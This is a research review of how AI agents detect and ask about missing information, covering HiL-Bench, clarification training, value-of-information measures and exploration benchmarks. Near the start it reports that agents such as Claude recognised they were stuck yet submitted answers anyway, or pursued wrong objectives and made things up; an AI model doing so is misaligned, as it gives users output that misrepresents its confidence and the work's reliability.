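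*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), Scale's announcement of the benchmark, reports that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures (runs in which an agent pursued the wrong objective or made something up). That figure represents nine of 20 database runs, all without a tool for asking questions. When Claude had such a tool, it did this in eight of 20 runs (40%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) for GPT-5.3 Codex, so it is hard to call this a trait of Claude's.

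### Looking makes it possible to ask

In a further test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the database questions and the tool for asking, but could not inspect the tables, run queries or look up business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

An agent asked for a school's "overall" rating has little reason to ask which rating the user means until it sees that the database has seven similar rating columns. The drop was smallest for contradictions, as we would expect, because both halves of a contradiction are often in the request itself. Opening a table is therefore useful partly because it shows the agent what to ask. An agent that weighs each step separately will undervalue opening the table, just as the short-sighted agent in the tiger problem saw no point in listening once.

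This result comes from one model on one set of tasks, and annotators designed the gaps to surface during the work, so the size of the drop partly reflects how well they did that. But it is good evidence against judging clarification by whether a model asks questions when first shown a request. It also suggests that a rule such as "ask all your questions before you start" would work badly on tasks like these.

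Exploring the environment can also make an agent less likely to ask the user a question. Trinh and colleagues argue that the further an agent explores a large codebase, the more chances it has to find and adopt a plausible pattern without noticing that the decision was the user's to make.

### One missed gap is enough to fail

An agent has to close every gap to pass a HiL-Bench task, so it can fail tasks much more often than it misses individual gaps. For example, if an agent closes each gap 60% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of closing all the gaps in a four-gap task in a single attempt is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

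| Chance of catching each gap | All four in one attempt | All four in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 7% |
| 60% | 13% | 34% |
| 80% | 41% | 79% |
| 90% | 66% | 96% |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught 61% of the gaps in database tasks. From that rate, the same calculation predicts a pass@3 of about 36%, close to the model's actual score of 39%. For GPT-5.4, the calculation predicts less than 1%, but the model scored 17%. Independence is a poor assumption there, probably because the gaps GPT-5.4 caught were concentrated in a few tasks.

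Trinh and colleagues seem mostly right to attribute the fall from full-information scores to poor judgment about when to ask. However, the drop from 91% to 39% makes that judgment look worse than it was, because the scoring was all-or-nothing and Claude resolved three in five of the gaps. Such scoring is fairer for a query, where one wrong definition returns a wrong number that nobody may notice, than for a report, where a reader might fix one wrong assumption in a minute.

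The simulated person also causes some failures. If the tool wrongly rejects 9% of good questions, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps and never rephrases would get all four answers only 69% of the time.

### Training an agent to ask

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to ask questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used stronger instructions and added a tool for asking, which raised success from 7% to 53% in the Codex harness but only from 3% to 15% in Claude Code. Such instructions probably work mainly by lowering the agent's threshold for asking.

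*HiL Bench* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on 120 tasks from one domain, then tested it on 30 unseen tasks from each domain. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

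These rewards favor asking. On a task with four gaps, a new hit adds 0.3 plus 0.25 and a miss subtracts 0.1, so a question raises the expected reward whenever its chance of hitting is above 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. A model could ask five useless questions for each good one and still get a net positive reward from asking.

| Test domain | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after training on the other domain | Ask-F1 after training on the same domain | pass@3 before | pass@3 after training on the same domain |
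|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Precision and recall both improved, so the model did more than lower its threshold. The gains in task completion are less certain because, with 30 test tasks, they amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

The most interesting result is the transfer between domains, from which Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve. That may be true, but the model could instead have learned that the tool is worth using and accepts only narrow questions, which would help equally in both domains. Every training and test task had information missing, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would not ask questions when a request was complete.

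Experiments that include clear requests suggest that training need not produce a nuisance:

- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a small model to ask about ambiguous questions on financial tables, then gave it two sets of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of them, far less often than on the ambiguous ones.
- In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.
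- *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used conversations in which a model had to work out which object a person meant. Before training, the model was no more accurate than one that never asked, and most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. A trained version asked in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the clear ones.

These are narrow tasks, and asking better questions does not always lead to many more completed tasks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a trained clarifier raised success in simulated customer service from 16.5% to 18.3% for a shop and from 13.3% to 17.3% for an airline, with less back-and-forth. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) likewise found that after training, a model asked slightly fewer questions and targeted them better.

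### How often agents ask in real use

The largest source of data on everyday use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic gives the rate on the most complex tasks as 16.4% of turns, compared with 7.1% in which the user interrupted. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

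Only some of these stops concerned missing information. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, and 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were about a vague or incomplete request, 12% were to ask for a password or access, and 11% were to ask for approval.

The agent asks more questions on more complex tasks, which is encouraging because those tasks presumably leave more unsaid. But these figures cannot show whether it asked at the right times, as Anthropic also points out. Calculating a hit rate or a false-alarm rate would require labels for the turns in which the agent *should* have asked, and there are none. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and a well-timed question might have made some of these interruptions unnecessary. The data do not include silent guesses that the user never noticed.

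The sessions date from late 2025 and early 2026, so they also describe models several generations old.

### Models released since the summer

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. The table compares pass@3 over all 300 tasks in the original paper with the figures on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026. The leaderboard figures have margins of error of about four to six points.

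| Model | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.7% |

The best models now do about as well when they must decide whether to ask for missing information as the spring's models did when given everything. Some of the rise may be an artefact, since Claude Opus 4.6's score rose 14 points between the paper and the leaderboard, and Scale doesn't explain why. But Fable 5.2 still scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 does on the leaderboard.

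The ranking should be read with caution. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta, which makes the Muse models, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, but Muse Wonder's lead over Fable 5.2 is well within the margin of error anyway. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies improvements as much as failures. On the earlier assumptions, an agent's score rises from 38% to 77% when the share of gaps it catches rises from about 62% to about 79%. At the higher level, it would still fail roughly three in five single attempts.

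Other recent evidence is less favorable. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that newer agents' stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely, but that they have not consistently improved at predicting which tasks they will fail. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate when it should stop and ask.

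Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four frontier models on 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers, where a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. For example, vehicle 1 might have to return by 10:00, which changes the best plan, while a matching fact about vehicle 2 sounds just as important but does not affect it. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that affected the best plan and 32% to 41% of the matching facts that did not. No model's difference exceeded 11 points, a *d′* of only about 0.3. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the problems, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The agents could run a solver before asking questions, so they were able to check which changes would upset a draft plan.

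## Choosing the question and the moment to ask it

An agent that has noticed a gap still has to decide what to ask. Researchers often rate a question by its *expected information gain*, the average amount of uncertainty the answer removes. They measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list are enough to find the right one.

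Suppose the sales report is equally likely to be any of eight files, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If the agent asks whether the report is among the first four, either answer leaves four candidates, so the agent gains 1 bit. If it asks whether the report is the first file, it gains all 3 bits from a yes, but the chance of a yes is one in eight. A no leaves seven candidates, a gain of 0.19 bits. The average gain is 3 ÷ 8 + 0.19 × 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.54 bits.

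A yes-or-no question generally yields the most information when both answers are equally likely. This still holds if the person answering sometimes makes mistakes, although every question then yields less. If one answer in ten is wrong, the even split yields 0.53 bits and the uneven one 0.25.

### Bits that change nothing

Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer would change what the agent does. Suppose eight colleagues are equally likely to have written the report, four in London and four in Paris. Asking which office the author works in gains one bit, but the agent would send the same file to the same people either way. If there is also a one-in-eight chance that the file is an unapproved draft, asking about that gains only 0.54 bits but could stop a bad email. With the payoffs of the tiger problem (10 for a good send, −100 for a bad one, 0 for doing nothing), the question about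 the draft is worth 8.75 and the question about the office is worth nothing.

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no informational value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. Permission is included because "may I open this folder?" can be worth asking even when the agent is almost sure of the reply.

Whether an agent should ask a question also depends on the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two guessing games, where a correct animal is worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. If two equally likely candidates remain, a question that separates them gains 1 bit in either game. But it raises the expected score by half a point in the animal game and five points in the diagnosis game, so an agent that loses one point per question should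 ask only about the diagnosis. An agent that used this calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. However, it was given the payoffs, and in an office someone would have to estimate them.

It can be hard to tell which facts would change a decision without working through it. In one of the planning problems that Tang and colleagues built, a factory blends candy from ingredients whose recorded prices are out of date. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 without changing the best blend, whereas correcting the price of maltose does change the blend.

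The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles, the early return of vehicle 1 matters a great deal to an agent that has only the records, but hardly at all to one that knows every other hidden fact. A 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference by itself but changes the best plan once the agent knows the other facts, so an agent that values each question separately at the start would never ask about it. On 17 large problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per problem and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

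Developers can train an agent to ask questions that help it reach the correct final answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward before scaling is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A surprising but irrelevant reply doesn't change the probability, so the reward is zero. The method requires the correct answer in advance, so it works only during training.

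### When exactly one fact is missing

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids having to compare partly useful questions by using problems that a single missing fact can settle. The model picks a question from a list. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many she has now. It should ask how many she started with. Asking how many she ate would not help, because the problem already states it, and "no questions needed" is also wrong.

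The benchmark has two sets of school mathematics problems, one in words and one in equations. In a third set, on logic, the task is to use rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" to work out whether Alice has some other trait. In a fourth, on planning, the task is to find the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks when part of the starting arrangement is hidden. Some of these planning problems need no question because the shortest plan is the same whatever the hidden part is.

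OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 98% of the equations and 91% of the word problems, but on only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. The lists in the two harder sets average about 38 and 46 variables, so these scores are well above chance. Still, a simple search program that looked ten steps deep scored 99.8% and 93.9% on those two sets.

Li and colleagues checked whether the models were failing because they couldn't solve the underlying problems, by looking only at problems a model could solve when given the missing fact. On planning, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy at choosing the question from 47% to 54%, so the choice was hard even when the model could solve the underlying problem.

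Filtering made almost no difference on logic, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers are true or false and a model had to get only one restored version of a problem right. Gemma 2 2B, a tiny model that almost never chose the right question, passed this filter on 1,101 of 1,150 problems. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about current models from their scores.

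### Good questions and poor shots

A good question helps only if the agent can use the answer. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tested both asking and using answers with a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. Four ships are hidden on an 8×8 grid. A captain may fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions, which a partner who sees the whole board answers. In the human study, 42 people played 126 games on 18 boards. Each model played every board three times as captain, with GPT-5 answering its questions.

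The researchers also built a program to help the captain. It keeps a large sample of boards that fit what the captain has seen and gives more weight to those that agree with the answers so far. The model proposes up to ten questions, each translated into code. The program runs them on the sampled boards to find the one with the highest expected information gain. The program can also pick the square most likely to contain a ship.

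The table gives the results. The calculation assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, so no question can yield more than 0.53 bits of information. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that gained nothing | Questions per game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
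| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| Llama, program picks questions | 0.47 | 0.2% | 14.8 | 0.393 |
| Llama, program picks shots | 0.27 | 14.6% | 14.3 | 0.685 |
| Llama, program picks both | 0.48 | 0.1% | 13.9 | 0.741 |
| Program alone, no questions | – | – | 0 | 0.614 |

Choosing better questions nearly doubled the information that Llama 4 Scout, a small model, gained from each one, but raised its score by only 0.026. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. When the program also chose Llama's shots, the better questions added 0.056, about twice as much. In the last row, a program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square did as well as people who asked eight questions per game. Most of Llama's difficulty was evidently in working out where to shoot, which more information could not fix.

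Timing made a smaller difference. Llama tended to use all its questions at the start, while people and GPT-5 saved some for later. Grand and colleagues added a rule that Llama should ask a question only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, discounted by 5%, is higher than the chance of a hit now. This raised Llama's score from 0.741 to 0.764, and Llama then beat GPT-5 in two thirds of matched games at about 1% of the price.

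The approach also worked in the game Guess Who?, where a player has eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. Seven would be enough if each question split the remaining characters evenly. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90% and Llama's from 30% to 72%. Both games have a known set of possibilities that a program can sample. Nobody has such a list for the ways a sales report might go wrong, so the method would be much harder to apply there.

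### What users can answer

A person who reports a software bug may not know the answers to an agent's questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which missing details do the most harm and which questions a user could plausibly answer. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask the questions for an agent.

Researchers read expert comments on 112 vague issues from SWE-bench and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote the issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out some of these categories of information. On 700 of the rewritten tasks, an agent running the open model Seed OSS 36B succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when given the full issues.

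The researchers ranked the categories by Shapley value, which is the average amount a factor adds to an outcome across every order in which the factors can be added. The first column below gives each category's share of the total importance, and the others show how two models later divided their questions among the categories.

| Category | Importance | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
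| What went wrong (error messages, faulty output) | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| How to implement the fix | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Software versions and settings | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| What should happen instead | 11% | 22% | 17% |
| Outside references | 7% | 2% | 6% |

Error messages plausibly rank first because they often point to the faulty file. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as only a trend. They also argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, 65% of the vague issues lack the expected behavior and 33% lack error information, while the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly omitted category and the most important one.

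The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. This definition assumes that the user knows exactly what is in the full issue, although a real person might know more or have forgotten some of it. Answerable questions tended to be about something concrete that the user could see or do, such as sharing an error log, giving a version number or running a test. A typical user could not answer "What is the middleware execution order?" As the number of questions rose, the share that were answerable fell, and success did not steadily improve.

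CLARITI is a version of Qwen3 8B trained with four equally weighted rewards. They favor questions that the issue does not already answer, that are specific to the issue, that the user can answer and that concern an important category. On 250 issues, with all questions asked before the agent started work, the results were:

| Who asked | Success | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
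| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 effectively tied, with CLARITI ahead by only three issues. The more important result is that CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 while recovering three quarters of the success lost to missing information. On one issue, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones.

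Why this worked is less clear. Only about 37% of the questions from either model were answerable. Training without the reward for answerability cut success to 24.4%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. But GPT-5 nano asked about the same share of answerable questions as that version and reached 29.6% success, so something else must have contributed. The experiment also allowed only one round of questions.

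### How an answer loses value

A good question can still come too late. An agent might spend 30 steps building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, from the accounting firm PwC, describes this loss with a simple bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

*VOI(t)* is the value of an answer that arrives at time *t*, and *C(t)* is the share of the work that already depends on the missing detail and that the agent cannot undo. If an answer at the start would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points, the same answer can add at most 16 points once *C(t)* reaches 60%.

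The bound is better read as a rough model than as a theorem. The paper defines *C* as a share of the actions taken so far, so a single early action that depended on the goal would make *C* equal to 1 and every later answer worthless. The formula makes sense only if *C* is a share of the whole task. The formula also assumes that committed work is lost, but an agent can often rewrite a file or rerun a query. The researchers did not measure *C* directly but predicted that it would rise quickly for a missing goal, which affects nearly every step, and more slowly for a missing input, which affects only the steps that use it.

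### Supplying the answer at fixed points

To test this, they took 84 of the LHAW variants and supplied the missing detail themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions. The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the usual length of a run with full instructions. In two further conditions, the agents received either the full instructions or no help. With three or four models per benchmark and three attempts each, the experiment comprised 6,048 runs.

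The table gives pass@3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A case is one model working on one variant.

| When the answer arrives | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, rules | TheAgentCompany, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no help) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
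| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Full instructions from the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Number of cases | 18 | 28 | 21 | 24 | 31 | 65 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at 10% of the run was almost as good as having it from the start. By 30%, most of the benefit was gone. These runs last only 6 to 20 actions, so the message at 10% usually came right after the first action.

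Input information lost value more slowly than goal information in absolute terms, from 0.46 at 10% to 0.36 at both 30% and 50%. But compared with no help, an early answer gained only 0.13 for inputs, against 0.38 for goals. About three quarters of the gain had disappeared by 30% in both cases, so the evidence that inputs can wait longer is weak.

On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still helped when it came 90% of the way through the run, with a success rate of 0.71 compared with 0.46 without it. If the bound holds, the agents had irreversibly committed no more than about a third of the work by then. This is plausible because agents can usually edit code. The kind of task may therefore matter at least as much as the kind of information.

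### Whether a late answer is worse than none

The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that delaying any kind of clarification past the middle of a run leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the rules 90% of the way through the run succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for those that never learned them. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped on that benchmark. The clearest apparent harm was from late input information on MCP-Atlas, where agents succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 33% for those that never received it. With 28 cases, that is a difference of about two.

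Many cells are this small, and one variant can contribute several cases because several models attempted it. Some results are better than those with full instructions, such as the perfect score for inputs at 10% on SWE-Bench Pro. Chance could explain this, or a short separate message may be harder to overlook than a line in a long prompt. Significance tests showed a clear benefit only for missing goals and rules in outcome-critical variants, and only up to 30% of the run.

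Wasted work follows a more consistent pattern. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% to 22% as the answer came later. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since some of the extra actions were useful exploration, but a late answer can evidently save the task and still leave the agent with much to redo.

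The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could decide whether and when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that the first two asked far too late about goals. But all these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where receiving the goal earlier or later made no measurable difference.

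In the main experiment, the agents received the right answer without having to think of the question, so the results show when an answer is most useful, not when an agent is ready to ask for it. The HiL-Bench results suggest that opening a few files first may make the question much better, with a short delay. The delay is worthwhile if looking doesn't commit the agent to anything, which is more often true of reading than of writing or sending.

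A draft plan is similarly easy to undo. Tang and colleagues let their agents revise a rejected plan up to twice. On the 16 smaller problems, the first plans from three of the four models lost between 18% and 63% of the possible score on average, and their final plans lost 13% or less. However, 43% of real people's replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user, so an agent working with people would have to ask again more often.

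## Exploring an environment whose state is hidden

Sometimes an agent knows its goal but nobody can answer its questions, so it has to investigate. For example, an agent might have to fix a company's nightly sales report that has stopped arriving. The cause could be a full disk, an expired password or a renamed database column.

| Part of the investigation | In this example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
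| Choosing a revealing action | Reading the error log, which would look different for each cause | Restarting the job, which fails the same way whatever the cause |
| Recording what it showed | Noting that the disk has free space | Losing that fact among thousands of lines of output and checking the disk again |
| Updating beliefs | Ruling out the disk and giving more weight to the other causes | Deleting files to free up space anyway |
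| Deciding when to stop | Starting the repair once one cause is likely enough | Changing the password after one vague error message, or reading logs all night |

All these failures have the same visible result: the report still doesn't arrive. Researchers have therefore used much simpler environments to find out which part goes wrong.

### Early experiments with bandits

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is about the simplest environment in which an agent must trade off exploring against collecting reward. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several buttons with unknown reward rates and sees only the result of the button it pressed. Each test of a button it is unsure about leaves one fewer press for the button that looks best so far.

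*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a text description of this game. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a point 60% of the time, and each of the other four gave a point 40% of the time. Most games lasted 100 rounds, and the prompts varied in several ways, such as whether they hinted at the need to explore.

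In so short a game, luck largely hides the difference between good and bad strategies. The true gap between two buttons is 0.2, but if an agent pressed each one 20 times, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 0.15. So the researchers looked for signs of lasting failure instead of comparing total rewards.

The most common sign was that after some point the agent never pressed the best button again. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 20 longer games. It behaved much like a greedy rule that tries every button once and then always presses the one with the best average. In this game, the best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first press 87% of the time. When both happen, the greedy rule never returns to the best button, because that button's average is zero and the average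 of a button that has given a reward stays above zero. This alone makes the greedy rule abandon the best button in about 35% of games.

Some other setups failed in the opposite way, by pressing all the buttons about equally often and never narrowing down the choice.

Only one setup explored well. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a running summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average reward. Over 40 games of 200 rounds, it collected about as much reward as Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. It failed when given the raw list of results instead of the summary. GPT-4 could evidently choose sensibly when it had a good summary, but could not produce one from the raw results. This is discouraging for harder environments, where it is less obvious what the summary should contain. For example, averages are of little use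 if there are many options and the agent has tried each only once or twice.

These results are out of date. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested are from June 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length, and newer models explore much better in other simple games. In Battleship, for example, GPT-5 got more information from each question than people did.

Xu and Fekri argue that repeated and irrelevant entries in a long history can mislead an agent. Their agent keeps a set of short facts about how things are related, adds to it after each observation and deletes outdated facts.

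### Covering a map and reaching a target

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on maps drawn in text. Each map has 19 by 21 cells, and the model is shown only the 5-by-5 area around it. Cells it has already been shown stay on the map, and it is always given its own position. It has at most 400 steps, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right without writing code or using tools.

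The models did two tasks, in separate runs. In the exploration task, the model has to reveal as much of the map as possible. In the navigation task, it has to reach a target whose position it knows from the start, but it can't see most of the walls in between. The table shows results on two of the three maps when the prompt contained no worked examples. Each figure comes from about 13 runs, and the numbers in brackets are the average number of steps in successful runs.

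| Model | Medium map: cells revealed | Medium map: target reached | Hard map: cells revealed | Hard map: target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% (48) | 89% | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.5% | 100% (52) | 59% | 100% (43) |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 0% | 63% | 100% (56) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 0% | 43% | 30% (207) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Random moves | 46% | 3% (316) | 36% | 8% (283) |

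Coverage, the share of a map that an agent reveals, is a poor measure of whether the agent found what it needed. GPT-5-mini revealed nearly all of the medium map but never reached its target, even with five examples in the prompt. The model may have kept entering the map's several dead-end bays because they seemed to lead toward the target. GPT-OSS-120B revealed only 59% of the hard map when asked to reveal all of it, yet it always reached the target, since it didn't need most of the map to find a route.

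Five of the nine models revealed less of the hard map than random moves did. Many of them tended to move up or right, so they got stuck in corners with walls above and to the right, sometimes for more than 100 steps. This looks like a failure to update beliefs, since the map showed the wall each time. The setup may also have caused some of the looping, because the researchers gave the models only the current map and the previous one, and a model with two maps can't tell that it was in the same corner ten steps ago. The researchers limited the history because longer histories had also led to loops.

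Even GPT-5 took 48 steps on the medium map, about twice the shortest route, which the paper gives as 25 steps in one place and 24 in another. Some of the extra steps were unavoidable, because no agent can reliably take the shortest route without knowing where the walls are. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left out conventional route-planning programs that discover the map as they go. Comparing GPT-5 with one of these programs would have shown how many of its extra steps were avoidable.

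The models that did best reason before answering, but so do DeepSeek-R1 and one of the Qwen models, which did badly. It is hard to say more about why with only three fixed maps. GPT-5-mini failed on the medium map and succeeded on the hard one, so the layout clearly matters a lot.

### Checking what an action does

An agent can also be wrong about the effects of its own actions. Fang and Ke (2025) built tasks around this problem in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*. In one, the agent moves a robot arm by sending coordinates, and the controller adds a fixed offset to every command. If the offset is one unit to the right, a command to go to (3, 2) takes the arm to (4, 2). An agent that only plans a new route after each miss will keep missing, because every plan contains the same error. It can instead send one command to see where the arm goes, then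 subtract the offset from later commands.

The benchmark has five families of tasks, each with an ordinary version and at least one altered version that hides a fact from the agent. Fang and Ke's own agent, InfoSeeker, has the language model plan some test actions, carries them out and summarises the results before planning the task itself. The test actions count toward a limit of 100 steps. The table compares InfoSeeker's success rates on the altered versions with the best result from four other planning methods running on the same model.

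| What the agent doesn't know | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | Gemini: best other method | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot arm has an offset | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| A mobile robot's controls are reversed | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| The paint container is dirty | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Some paint tubes have wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
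| Which block is in storage (one stack) | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Which block is in storage (several stacks) | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points matches the first row for Gemini, the largest difference in the table. Across all six rows, InfoSeeker succeeded an average of 53% of the time with Gemini, compared with 18% for the best single alternative. With GPT-4o, the figures were 40% and 24%. InfoSeeker had little advantage in the ordinary versions, where the agent's assumptions were correct.

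The other methods used the same models and could have tried the same test actions. InfoSeeker did better mainly because it prompted the model to investigate, so these models could evidently investigate better than they did by default. The experiment doesn't show that the models would identify when an investigation was needed, because InfoSeeker looks for information on every task.

Finding the hidden fact was also not always enough. With several stacks of blocks, GPT-4o succeeded in 38% of InfoSeeker's runs even in the ordinary version, where it knew what was in storage, so it must often have failed at the stacking. With the robot arm, GPT-4o fell from 100% in the ordinary version to 22% with the offset. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether it failed to discover the offset or discovered it but failed to correct for it.

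Fang and Ke describe these environments as noisy, but the offset never changes, so one careful test is enough to find it. If the arm missed by a random amount each time, the agent would have to repeat the test and decide when it had enough evidence, as in the tiger problem. Both models are old, and a current model might well check the controls without being prompted to.

### Why familiar benchmarks measure exploration poorly

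By Li and colleagues' definition, tests of web navigation, code repair and online research all take place in partially observable environments. Exploration matters in these tests, as o1's hasty submissions to METR showed, but the tests are a weak measure of how well an agent explores.

The hidden facts are usually easy to look up. An agent can search a whole code repository for a function name in a second, and opening a file changes nothing. In a bandit problem, by contrast, each press of a bad button uses up a chance to press a good one, and on an unfamiliar computer network a careless probe can set off an alarm. When looking carries no penalty, the best strategy is to look at everything that might matter, and an agent that reads 40 files before finding the bug gets the same score as one that goes straight to it.

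The score also combines an agent's ability to find a bug with its ability to fix it. Suppose one agent finds the faulty file 60% of the time and can repair it in 80% of those cases, while another finds it 80% of the time and can repair it in 60% of those cases. Both solve 48% of the tasks. If the evaluator told both agents where the bug was, and the bugs they would otherwise miss were no harder to repair, the first would score 80% and the second 60%. This extra run measures repair separately from search, just as the fully specified baseline measures an agent's ability to do the task separately from its ability to handle missing instructions.

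### Benchmarks that separate finding from doing

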